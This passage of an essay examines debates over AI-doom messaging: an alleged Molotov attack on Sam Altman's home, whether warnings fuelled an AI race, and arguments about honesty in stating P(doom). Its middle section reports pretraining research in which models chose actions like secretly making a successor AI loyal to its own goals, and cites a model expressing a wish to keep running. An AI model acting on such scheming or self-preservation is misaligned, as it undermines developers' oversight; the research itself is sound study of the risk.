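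The lawyer and parents of the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home say he was having a severe mental health crisis and call the attack a property crime at best, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that more details about his mental health emerged at a court hearing in July. Mental illness wouldn't rule out fear of extinction as a cause, because it could affect how he acted on a belief that other people hold calmly.

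Two days after the attack, someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at the same property. Police arrested two people, but Thubron reports no motive, so the incident isn't evidence that fear of extinction leads to violence. Not everyone who praised the first attack online was worried about extinction. Some feared AI would wreck the economy, and some compared the attack to the killing of a health insurance executive.

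### Who is to blame for it

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the pessimists, telling Fortune (2026) that when people like Yudkowsky "keep insisting that human extinction is imminent", nobody should be surprised if this drives someone to extreme action. She also criticised the pause campaigner Holly Elmore for "raising the stakes about doom", but acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

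Someone who attacks an AI executive out of fear of AI has to believe that AI is likely to kill people, that peaceful methods will fail, and that violence would help. A forecast of near-certain doom encourages the first two beliefs. It may also weaken prison as a deterrent, since a long sentence means little to someone who expects everyone to be dead in five years. But it should undermine the third belief, because attacking one executive is pointless if humanity will die whatever anyone does.

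A conditional warning such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" leaves people with hope, but it also implies that their lives depend on what a few identifiable people do next. So the pessimists' move from forecasts to conditional warnings probably reduces despair, but it may not reduce the risk of violence and could even increase it.

The exact probability may not matter much to someone tempted by violence. A 95% chance of losing 8 billion people is 7.6 billion expected deaths and a 20% chance is 1.6 billion, but a person who would kill to prevent the larger number would presumably also kill to prevent the smaller. A sense that time is running out seems more dangerous. In December 2025, according to The Decoder, the accused told members of PauseAI's Discord server that midnight was near and it was "time to actually act". A moderator replied that PauseAI would ban him if he called for violence.

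PauseAI condemned the attack. It said he had joined its public server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement with the group. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

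PauseAI also argues that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone and violently if they have no peaceful way to act. That is plausible, but the accused had found a peaceful group and allegedly turned to violence anyway. We can't count the people who might have become violent without such a group.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said after the attack that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. Some of the company's technical staff publicly disagreed, and one objected to lumping all AI critics together as "doomers". Someone quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) took a middle position. They didn't think it was appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but said people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification for extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". That seems right, and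 it applies to moderates too. Someone who gives a one in three chance of catastrophe within a few years also has reason to say plainly that violence is wrong and would not help.

### What Yudkowsky said about desperate acts

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary reader asks whether it would be rational to do something unethical, such as lying to supporters or robbing banks, if it might save the world. Yudkowsky replies at length that such plans don't work. He says some people naturally notice the less obvious consequences of a bank robbery, such as the chance of getting caught and the damage to everyone else who supports the cause. He tells those who see only the money going to the poor to stop calculating consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

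He then applies this to himself, saying he is a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending because he won't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes. Since he thinks no such act would save the world, his pessimism is part of what restrains him.

This is less reassuring about his readers. Someone who accepts his forecast but becomes convinced that a particular act of violence would work has lost that restraint and would have to rely on ordinary morality. Yudkowsky seems aware of the problem. When the imaginary reader says some of his fans don't seem safe, Yudkowsky replies that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had known this would happen.

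The reader also asks him whether he should speak so plainly if it may drive some people to desperation. He answers that keeping quiet to avoid panic hadn't worked, and that other people's panic can't do much more harm because "there are no plans left to avoid disrupting." He also thinks that if humanity survives, it will be partly because people talked openly about the danger, even though some who overheard reacted badly.

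The claim that there was nothing left to disrupt was debatable in 2022 and is clearly out of date now. MIRI now puts its hopes in politics, and lawmakers in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. A violent supporter could lose those bills votes. Lehane's response shows how easily the companies can turn an attack into an argument against their critics. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that extreme acts are useless, but it also means that his plain speaking could do more harm than he thought.

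People would still fear AI if the pessimists stayed silent. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and after the attack on his home he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to tone down their rhetoric. The case shows that fear of extinction can contribute to violence. But the words about extinction quoted in the complaint don't show who persuaded the alleged attacker, and a single alleged attack is very little evidence of how often this will happen.

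### Whether the warnings advertise AI

In "The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers", a 2025 essay in *Palladium* magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people who feared AI helped create the industry they were afraid of. Landau-Taylor has spent years on the edges of the rationalist community.

Landau-Taylor's case rests partly on who funded the AI labs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, whom Landau-Taylor considers the rationalists' most important donor, was also an early backer of DeepMind. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million.

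Altman made a similar point in February 2023, when he posted that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The post is the first example in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a LessWrong thread. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know why people started OpenAI.

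Landau-Taylor also predicts that the American government will "drive research and development for military purposes" if campaigners convince it that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. He says the government has done this with other powerful technologies over the past century and won't regulate AI to a halt.

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* made the related argument that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it, and that this helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

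### What a government would have to believe

Whether a warning encourages a race depends on which parts of it the audience believes. In an invented example, a government gives a score of 100 to being first to build a superintelligence that turns out to be safe, 60 to a world in which nobody builds one, 20 to living under a rival's safe superintelligence, and 0 to everyone dying. The table gives the average score of each choice, assuming that the chance of superintelligence killing everyone is the same whoever builds it.

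| | 20% chance it kills everyone | 95% chance it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Build it first | 80 | 5 |
| Hold back while a rival builds it | 16 | 1 |
| Nobody builds it | 60 | 60 |

A government that believes the 20% figure values building superintelligence at 80 and a treaty under which nobody builds it at 60, so it would rather build. If it believes the 95% figure, the value of building falls to 5, and it would much rather sign. If pessimists convinced governments that superintelligence is dangerous as well as powerful, those governments would have less reason to race than if a moderate had convinced them.

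But a government that is sure its rival will go ahead still does better by building, even at 95%, though only by 5 to 1. The belief that somebody will build it anyway therefore encourages a race at any level of danger. Yudkowsky expressed that belief in his 2022 post, and AI companies give much the same reason for continuing. Amodei, in an essay quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He has an interest in saying this because he runs one of the companies in the race, but nobody will try to negotiate an agreement that everyone thinks is impossible.

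The other way to encourage a race is to convince people of AI's power but not its danger. Trump seems convinced only of its power. He wants to keep America's lead in "Super Intelligence" but calls fears about it a hoax. Another example, suggested in the LessWrong thread, is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", in which he predicted AGI within a few years and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He took the dangers seriously but did not say that doom was nearly certain.

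### What Landau-Taylor's readers said

Landau-Taylor's essay got a mixed reception on LessWrong. The person who shared it there disagreed with much of it but called it the best sociological account they had seen of the past decade's efforts to reduce the risk.

Several objections were about the purpose of slowing AI down. Landau-Taylor says that the only policy these campaigners mostly agree on is to "buy time", which he interprets as waiting for better institutions. One reader replied that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical research, which accumulates year after year, as institutional progress often doesn't. Another said that most AI policy groups were working towards things like greater transparency, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, rather than a pause.

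One reader said his prediction about the military was the belief they most wished people in the movement hadn't held ten years earlier, because the movement might have tried something better. Another said that worries about military use were the main reason the movement had mostly stayed away from governments until two or three years before. If so, some people worried about AI avoided Washington because they feared starting an arms race, and the message they took to Silicon Valley instead may have helped start a race between companies.

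A more hopeful reader thought that if officials came to care much more about both AI safety and AI progress, government involvement would speed up safety more. By this reader's figures, the world spends about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. A government could multiply safety spending by 100 for $10 billion, but nobody could afford to do the same for capabilities. This is a good point, though a defence ministry might not choose to spend the money on safety.

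One person supported Landau-Taylor by citing their own experience. They had avoided posting about AI and had contacted people privately instead. They said they might not have accomplished much, but "at least I didn't help OpenAI happen".

### What would have happened without the warnings

If nobody had warned about AI, DeepMind might have struggled to find its first investors, and OpenAI might not exist in its present form. But researchers were already greatly improving neural networks in the early 2010s, and large technology companies had obvious reasons to fund the work. Somebody would probably have built systems like today's, perhaps a few years later. Those years would have been valuable to anyone who thinks humanity needs time. On the other hand, the world might have reached the same point with far fewer safety researchers, and with company heads who had never thought about extinction.

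This is a guess, but claims of near-certain doom in particular probably did not prompt the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which all existed before Yudkowsky announced in April 2022 that survival was unattainable. The people who funded and founded them had mostly heard an earlier message, that AI would be enormously powerful and that everything depended on getting it right. That message gives an ambitious person a reason to start an AI company, while someone who believed the company would almost certainly kill them would seem to have little reason to start one.

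Since 2022, the race has had other causes. Companies have made a lot of money from AI, and governments compete over it as they have over other useful technologies. The warnings may have led some officials to take AI more seriously, but one of them, Burnham, responded by seeking an international agreement.

### Text that teaches models to misbehave

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, a company trains the model to predict vast amounts of text, some of which describes AI systems that lie, seize power or kill people. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that training models to predict such text may make them more likely to behave that way. He wants people to avoid the "dark irony" of creating evil AI because they worried that AI would be evil.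 He had earlier advised LessWrong readers to treat Yudkowsky's talk of doom as just another claim to evaluate.

AI safety writing has affected a model's behaviour in at least one case. In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers had told a model about a fictional chicken company called Jones Foods. A commenter pointed out that an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the company had been involved in its training.

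Another commenter was less convinced by an example in Turner's post. Researchers had estimated which training documents most influenced a model's answer expressing a desire to keep running. The top document was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the second was a story about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories that don't mention AI.

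### The pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of this idea. They trained several versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied only the text about AI.

The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For a second, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which cut about 9% of the documents. For a third, they added about 1% of artificial documents to the ordinary text, in which AIs faced a difficult choice and did the wrong thing. For a fourth, they added a similar amount in which AIs did the right thing. The added documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and science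 fiction.

They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had another AI write the scenarios from texts about AI safety. They based the artificial documents on the scenarios drawn from articles, but not on those drawn from textbooks, so that they could test whether any effect would spread to new situations.

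Finally, they put the models through post-training, which uses example conversations and comparisons of better and worse answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
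| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding bad examples throughout pretraining raised the rate of bad choices only slightly, from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the textbook questions. The rise may partly reflect the model moving closer to guessing, since random picks would be bad 50% of the time. After post-training, this model chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to correct.

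The effect was much larger when the researchers saved the bad examples for a short final stage of pretraining, where they made up half the text. That model chose the bad action 74% of the time, and was still 11 percentage points worse than the ordinary model after post-training. This is good evidence that descriptions of misbehaving AI can make a model worse, but companies don't normally end pretraining with so many stories about treacherous AI.

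The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is more relevant, because it involves what people have actually written about AI. Removing most of that writing cut bad choices by 14 points, but after post-training the difference was only 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers instructed the models.

The researchers tested small models on multiple-choice questions, not advanced AI systems acting in the world. They trained each version only once, and their post-training was simpler than leading companies' and wasn't aimed at the kinds of misbehaviour they measured. Turner himself still called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

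### Forecasts and stories

The experiment did not test forecasts of doom separately from stories about bad AI. The filter removed both, along with a lot of harmless writing about AI, and the artificial documents described what AIs did in particular situations, not how likely humanity was to survive. So we can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from forecasts like Yudkowsky's and how much came from stories about AIs like HAL 9000.

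Tice and colleagues compared different kinds of good examples. Fiction about kind and reliable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a friendly AI companion, helped much less than documents that directly described how AIs behave in dangerous situations. If the same is true of bad examples, an essay explaining how an AI would deceive its makers could do more harm than a film about killer robots. But the more effective documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which may explain the difference.

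The author's stated probability probably doesn't matter much. An essay that puts the chance of doom at 95% and one that puts it at 30% may both describe an AI that hides its goals until it is strong enough to take over, and a model could learn the same behaviour from either. Moderates have also written plenty of text that could be harmful in this way. Jones Foods, for example, came from a careful experiment by safety researchers, not from a prediction that everyone would die.

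Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI risk, worried that people would use Turner's post to attack pessimists unfairly. He asked Turner to say that the solution is to change the AIs, not human discussion. Turner at first resisted, saying that whether people should have written about AI doom was an empirical question. He also thought the world would have been better off without much of that speculation, which he considered misleading and low-quality. But he then added a note saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that censoring themselves wouldn't make a noticeable difference among trillions of other tokens.

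Another reader found it hard to imagine how writing about dangerous AI could have been a mistake. If raw human text is safe to train on, the writing did no harm, and if it isn't, people needed to discuss the danger to find that out. The only exception would be if everything people write were safe to train on except their warnings about AI, and even then, *2001: A Space Odyssey* had already added such a warning to the text.

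The experiment also suggests a way to reduce the harm without asking people to stop publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues cut the rate of bad choices to 9% before post-training by adding good examples while keeping all the ordinary writing about AI. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 13% of the time, about the same as the 16% for a model that had good examples and no warnings. But its average score on general tests of ability dropped by about 4 percentage points.

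## The argument that honesty comes first

Even if every complaint about the effects of their message is true, the pessimists can reply that they believe doom is nearly certain and that people should say what they believe, especially about whether everyone is going to die.

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post, an imaginary reader asks whether to lie and pretend that everything is fine, so that people at least die happy. Yudkowsky says no and gives several reasons, which don't all support the same conclusion.

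One argument is moral. He thinks deceiving people about their own deaths is undignified and paternalistic. You can agree with this without accepting his forecast. People who expect to live for decades make different choices about children, savings and votes than people who expect to live for five years. Hiding a danger from people means partly making those choices for them, which would be wrong even if they never found out.

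Yudkowsky also argues that if good people lied, their words would be "meaningless as information-theoretic signals". Nobody could learn anything from a reassurance that good people would give whether or not it was true.

His last reason is that lying would make coordination harder. The imaginary reader suggests lying to supporters about how much hope there is, in order to win resources, while keeping everyone else calm and out of the way. Yudkowsky replies that if a real chance of survival appeared, the liars would need other people's help and would first have to undo their deceptions. "Why should they believe anything you say?" he asks. If the chance of survival were literally zero, this argument would fail because there would be nothing to coordinate on, and lying would be wrong only for the moral reason.

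### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is gravely dangerous, and knows that experts tend to sound the alarm 90% of the time when the danger is grave and 10% of the time when it isn't.

Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be gravely dangerous, and the experts would sound the alarm about 90 of them. They would also sound it about 90 of the 900 others. Half of all alarms would be correct, so an alarm should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%:

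P(grave danger, given an alarm) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose the experts exaggerate, and sound the alarm for 60% of the technologies that aren't gravely dangerous. They still catch 90 of the gravely dangerous ones, but they also raise 540 false alarms. Of the 630 alarms, 90 are correct, so hearing one raises the listener's estimate of grave danger to just 14%.

Experts who want to keep people calm can do even more damage. If they soften their words so much that they raise alarms equally often whether or not the danger is grave, the listener learns nothing from an alarm and keeps the estimate at 10%.

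| What experts do | Alarms when danger is grave | Alarms when it isn't | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak candidly | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Soften everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Hold back half their alarms | 45% | 5% | 50% | 6% |

The last row shows what happens if experts never say anything false but withhold half their alarms. The listener can trust an alarm as much as before, but hears no alarm in 55 of the 100 dangerous cases.

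So the example counts against both exaggeration and concealment. It also shows that experts who exaggerate can make candid experts less credible. If half the experts are candid, half exaggerate and the listener can't tell them apart, the average rate of false alarms is 35%, and an alarm from a candid expert raises the listener's estimate to only 22%.

But the listener in this example knows how often the experts are wrong. A listener who didn't know the experts had started exaggerating would still jump to 50%, so exaggeration can work for a while.

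Sincerity also makes no difference to the calculation. An expert who sincerely raises false alarms in 60% of the harmless cases is just as uninformative as one who lies in them. Yudkowsky's argument gives pessimists a good reason not to pretend to be moderates, but it doesn't show that their alarms are very informative, because that depends on good judgement as well as honesty.

### The same standard for high and low estimates

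After Bensinger posted the clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed, a reader mentioned the confusion and concern that Yudkowsky's views had caused. Bensinger suspected a double standard. He replied that high and low P(doom)s are both factual claims, and that an ideal reasoner would by default scrutinise an optimist as much as a pessimist. He was wary of any norm that would lead people with worrying views to censor themselves.

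The reader replied that they were objecting to Yudkowsky, and perhaps others, announcing an extreme probability of doom without explaining the reasoning or what had changed their minds. The reader wasn't asking for high estimates to meet a higher standard. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that most other approaches to alignment would fail, but he apparently didn't want everyone else to give up or come and work for MIRI, so some people felt "hung out to dry".

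Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had been publishing long conversations to explain its thinking. The reader thought these were too long and complicated for many people, and noted that the blogger Scott Alexander had summarised one. Bensinger agreed that MIRI was overdue to collect its main conclusions in one place.

Bensinger is right about the standard, and the reader's request is compatible with it. Someone who puts doom at 99% is as confident as someone who puts it at 1%, since each is giving odds of 99 to 1, so both should give their listeners equally good reasons. Critics who want pessimists to keep quiet because a mistaken forecast could leave people without pensions should worry at least as much that a mistaken reassurance could lead to people's deaths.

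### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Pessimists can also use this argument against moderates. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of lying to the public. They had discussed a halt to AI development with investors, politicians and safety researchers. They wrote that too many of these people privately wished that progress towards AGI would stop, but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible because they feared losing influence if they asked for anything more extreme.

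The people Leahy and Alfour accused mostly said they had never stated anything false. The two reject this defence because they count it as lying to hide one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others, whatever the intention. They also think staying quiet is bad strategy, because every adviser who does so makes it harder for the next one to speak.

They wanted people to say openly that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, and that without a stop there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die. A person can believe both claims without being anywhere near certain of doom. So this is an argument for moderates to speak up too, and it gives no special support to forecasts that put the chance of doom at 95%.

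Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company says which dangerous abilities in its AI would require stronger safeguards or a pause. They said that safety researchers had praised these policies much more loudly than they had expressed their wish for a stop, and that this let the companies portray a moratorium as extreme. They wrote that "the loudest silence" was from Paul Christiano.

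### Replies from the accused

Christiano answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which he had written the week before because several people had asked for a statement. In it, he says that pausing immediately would probably be the safest action in an ideal world. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware would reduce the risk more than company policies could. But he thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He thought very good policies, backed by regulation and international coordination, might cut the risk tenfold.

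Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023), "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He was much less sure about a partial pause, which might drive researchers to other countries or lead to a frantic race when it ended. He favoured company policies partly because people who disagreed with him about the risk could support them too. But he acknowledged that people might mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition to a pause, and said he didn't want to be even a small obstacle if many others turned out to agree with him.

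Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would "absolutely press" a magic button that stopped all progress towards AGI for 50 years. But he objected to demanding that people say such things. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that climate change was real, but that pressuring them to endorse remedies such as shrinking the economy had hurt it. He wanted people to be clear about the danger without having to support a policy they thought would work badly in practice.

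In the discussion of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a commenter replied to Hubinger that a person can say one policy would solve the problem and another is more likely to work in practice, without endorsing the first. Hubinger thought that was a lot of nuance to convey to the general public. The commenter was happy to leave it off bumper stickers, but wanted it in every detailed policy proposal so that everyone with real influence would know what the experts would ideally like. A second commenter distinguished between opposing a pause because it would be done badly and not supporting one only because it is unlikely to happen. This commenter understood Yudkowsky and Soares to object only to the latter.

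Other replies disputed the charge itself. Ryan Greenblatt, who put his P(doom) at about 35%, thought many of the accused didn't hold the belief they were supposedly hiding. Some thought good regulation short of a stop could bring the risk below 10%. Others weren't sure which kind of pause would help, since one that stopped large training runs but not chip production might achieve little. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the accused to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass, which isn't dishonest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20.

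Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, said that accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence makes it almost impossible to find the truth together. He also described a truck that had been circling London's Parliament Square. It played a video of Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom and had a message attacking responsible scaling on the back. ControlAI had hired the truck while running its campaign anonymously. The group's website soon named a director who also worked at Conjecture.

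Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the quotations on the truck were accurate. But he worried that passers-by would conclude that the people quoted agreed with the rest of the campaign, when Christiano was a leading supporter of responsible scaling. If they did, ControlAI would have misled people using only accurate quotations, which is lying by Leahy and Alfour's definition.

The essay was unfair to Christiano, who had given his views when people asked. But the two statements are useful, and Christiano and Karnofsky both say they wrote them because people wanted to know where they stood. One participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who leave their beliefs unstated make it harder for others to be honest, but she thought the words "lying" and "cowardice" were wrong. She had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but had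 become more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington.

### Silence and emphasis

Most of the difficult cases lie between telling a lie and staying silent. A campaigner who privately puts the chance of doom at 95% is lying if she tells a senator that the risk is small, but not if she goes to a dinner and doesn't mention AI.

In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Eli Tyre writes that many people in AI policy argue for regulation by warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. He thinks they sincerely believe this, but that most of them are more worried about AI taking over, and leave that out because it sounds less credible. He had spoken to a number of them while evaluating a grant, though he stressed that they knew far more about government than he did.

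Tyre doesn't call this lying, because people in politics normally leave out much of what they think. He would call it lying if they were asked directly about a takeover and understated the risk as they saw it. He still finds the habit disturbing, because officials might fail to act in time if every adviser who could give a serious warning is protecting their own credibility. He also thought established advisers were pressing newcomers to be equally discreet, for fear that a clumsy meeting would turn officials against a good idea. He had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who spoke openly about a takeover and lost standing for it. He argued that such talk would sound much less strange if 50 respected people spoke up together.

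The best version of the coordination argument is that the advisers may all be wrong to stay quiet, even if each is right that speaking alone would be damaging. ControlAI's experience in Britain fits this, since its first ten supporters were the hardest to recruit.

Alfour defends a broader definition of lying in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*. He defines it as communicating "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. He accepts that lying is sometimes justified, for example to a murderer looking for your friend, and that people may lie to protect their private lives. But he wants much higher standards when the subject is human extinction, because people could coordinate better if everyone's real opinions were public.

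But people always leave things out. Daniel Filan pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people who meet him probably assume he doesn't. Nobody would call him a liar for that. Scott Alexander has argued for keeping the word "lie" for statements that the speaker knows are false, since an accusation of lying tells us almost nothing if the word applies to almost everything.

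A ban on false statements isn't enough to ensure honesty either. According to *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, whenever people speak, they have reasons other than informing their listeners for choosing what to say. Someone who says only true things will still tend to pick the ones that make them look good, and someone who wants to mislead can nearly always find a true statement that will do it.

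A reasonable test is whether the listener would feel deceived on learning what the speaker really thought. An adviser who persuades a senator to support a biosecurity bill by talking about biological weapons has given good reasons for that bill. But if the adviser also let the senator believe that experts weren't worried about losing control of AI, the senator would have a right to be angry.

### Tone, numbers and uncertainty

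Being honest puts very few limits on tone. Yudkowsky opposes both lying and wailing in the streets, so he evidently thinks people can control how they express a belief without misrepresenting it. His scorn for other people's research may be sincere, but he could have left it out when saying that a plan would fail. The argument for honesty also doesn't show whether bluntness will persuade a politician.

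Small choices of wording can matter too. Someone who wants AI progress to stop could honestly say that it would stop in "an ideal world" or in "a saner world", the phrase in Leahy and Alfour's essay. Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, asked about the wording "in an ideal world, we'd stop all AI progress". Another commenter thought "ideal" made a stop sound unachievable, while "sane" implied that people were behaving badly and could do better.

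People can be honest without publishing a number. A listener may learn as much from "I think this will probably kill us" as from "87%", particularly since people use P(doom) for different events. Someone who does give a number can also say how firm it is. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky puts the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, if developers build it soon on something like today's course, at "between 10-90%". The range is enormous, but readers can see from it that he is sure the risk is above 10%, and he doesn't claim more precision than he has.

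Reporting uncertainty can also be a way to avoid a question. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked several witnesses what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, began his answer with "I don't know", called the question difficult, and moved on to policies that would help either way. Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Hubinger was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought calling it lying was a stretch. A third commenter called it hiding, which he considered different from lying. None of them could know what Matheny privately thought, and Matheny may really not have known the answer.

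Tyre suggested that a worried expert could have said that forecasting AI is very hard and nobody can be confident. The expert could then have added that, after years of following the subject, their best guess is that the fears of catastrophe are credible. That answer is as modest as "I don't know" and far more informative.

A pessimist can do the same in the other direction. "I put it at 95%, most researchers put it much lower, and this is what would change my mind" is at least as honest as "95%". So is "we will almost certainly die unless governments stop this", if the speaker believes a stop would work. Saying what people could do doesn't make a forecast less truthful. A speaker who thinks nothing would help shouldn't pretend otherwise, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt would help, though they doubt that governments will agree to one.

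The honesty argument therefore supports the pessimists against anyone who wants them to understate their beliefs, but it doesn't justify any particular way of stating them, such as the title of the 2022 post or its contemptuous remarks about other people's research.

### Was "0%" candid?

Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky's "0%" chance of survival was colloquial, and a careful reader can tell from the post itself that Yudkowsky was rounding. He measures progress in log odds, and a chance of exactly zero has no finite log odds, so doubling it couldn't count as progress. He also describes a scheme whose chances look "more like 0.1% than 0".

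So "0%" wasn't a lie, but it was unclear. Readers had to guess how small a chance Yudkowsky meant, and a few of them cared a lot about the answer. One reader, who took a long time to work out whether the post gave his real opinions, hesitated to call it "candid". The post's joking assurance that it was an April Fool's prank probably added to the confusion. Alfour's *On lies and liars* counts making things sound worse than they are as a way to lie without saying anything technically false. He and Leahy had praised Yudkowsky as one of the clearest voices calling for a stop, but "0%" comes close to being a lie of this kind.

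It also fails the equal standard Bensinger asked for. If the head of an AI company said the chance of his product killing everyone was 0%, and later explained that he had been speaking colloquially and meant 0.4%, pessimists would be furious. They would be right, because 0.4% of 8 billion people is 32 million expected deaths.
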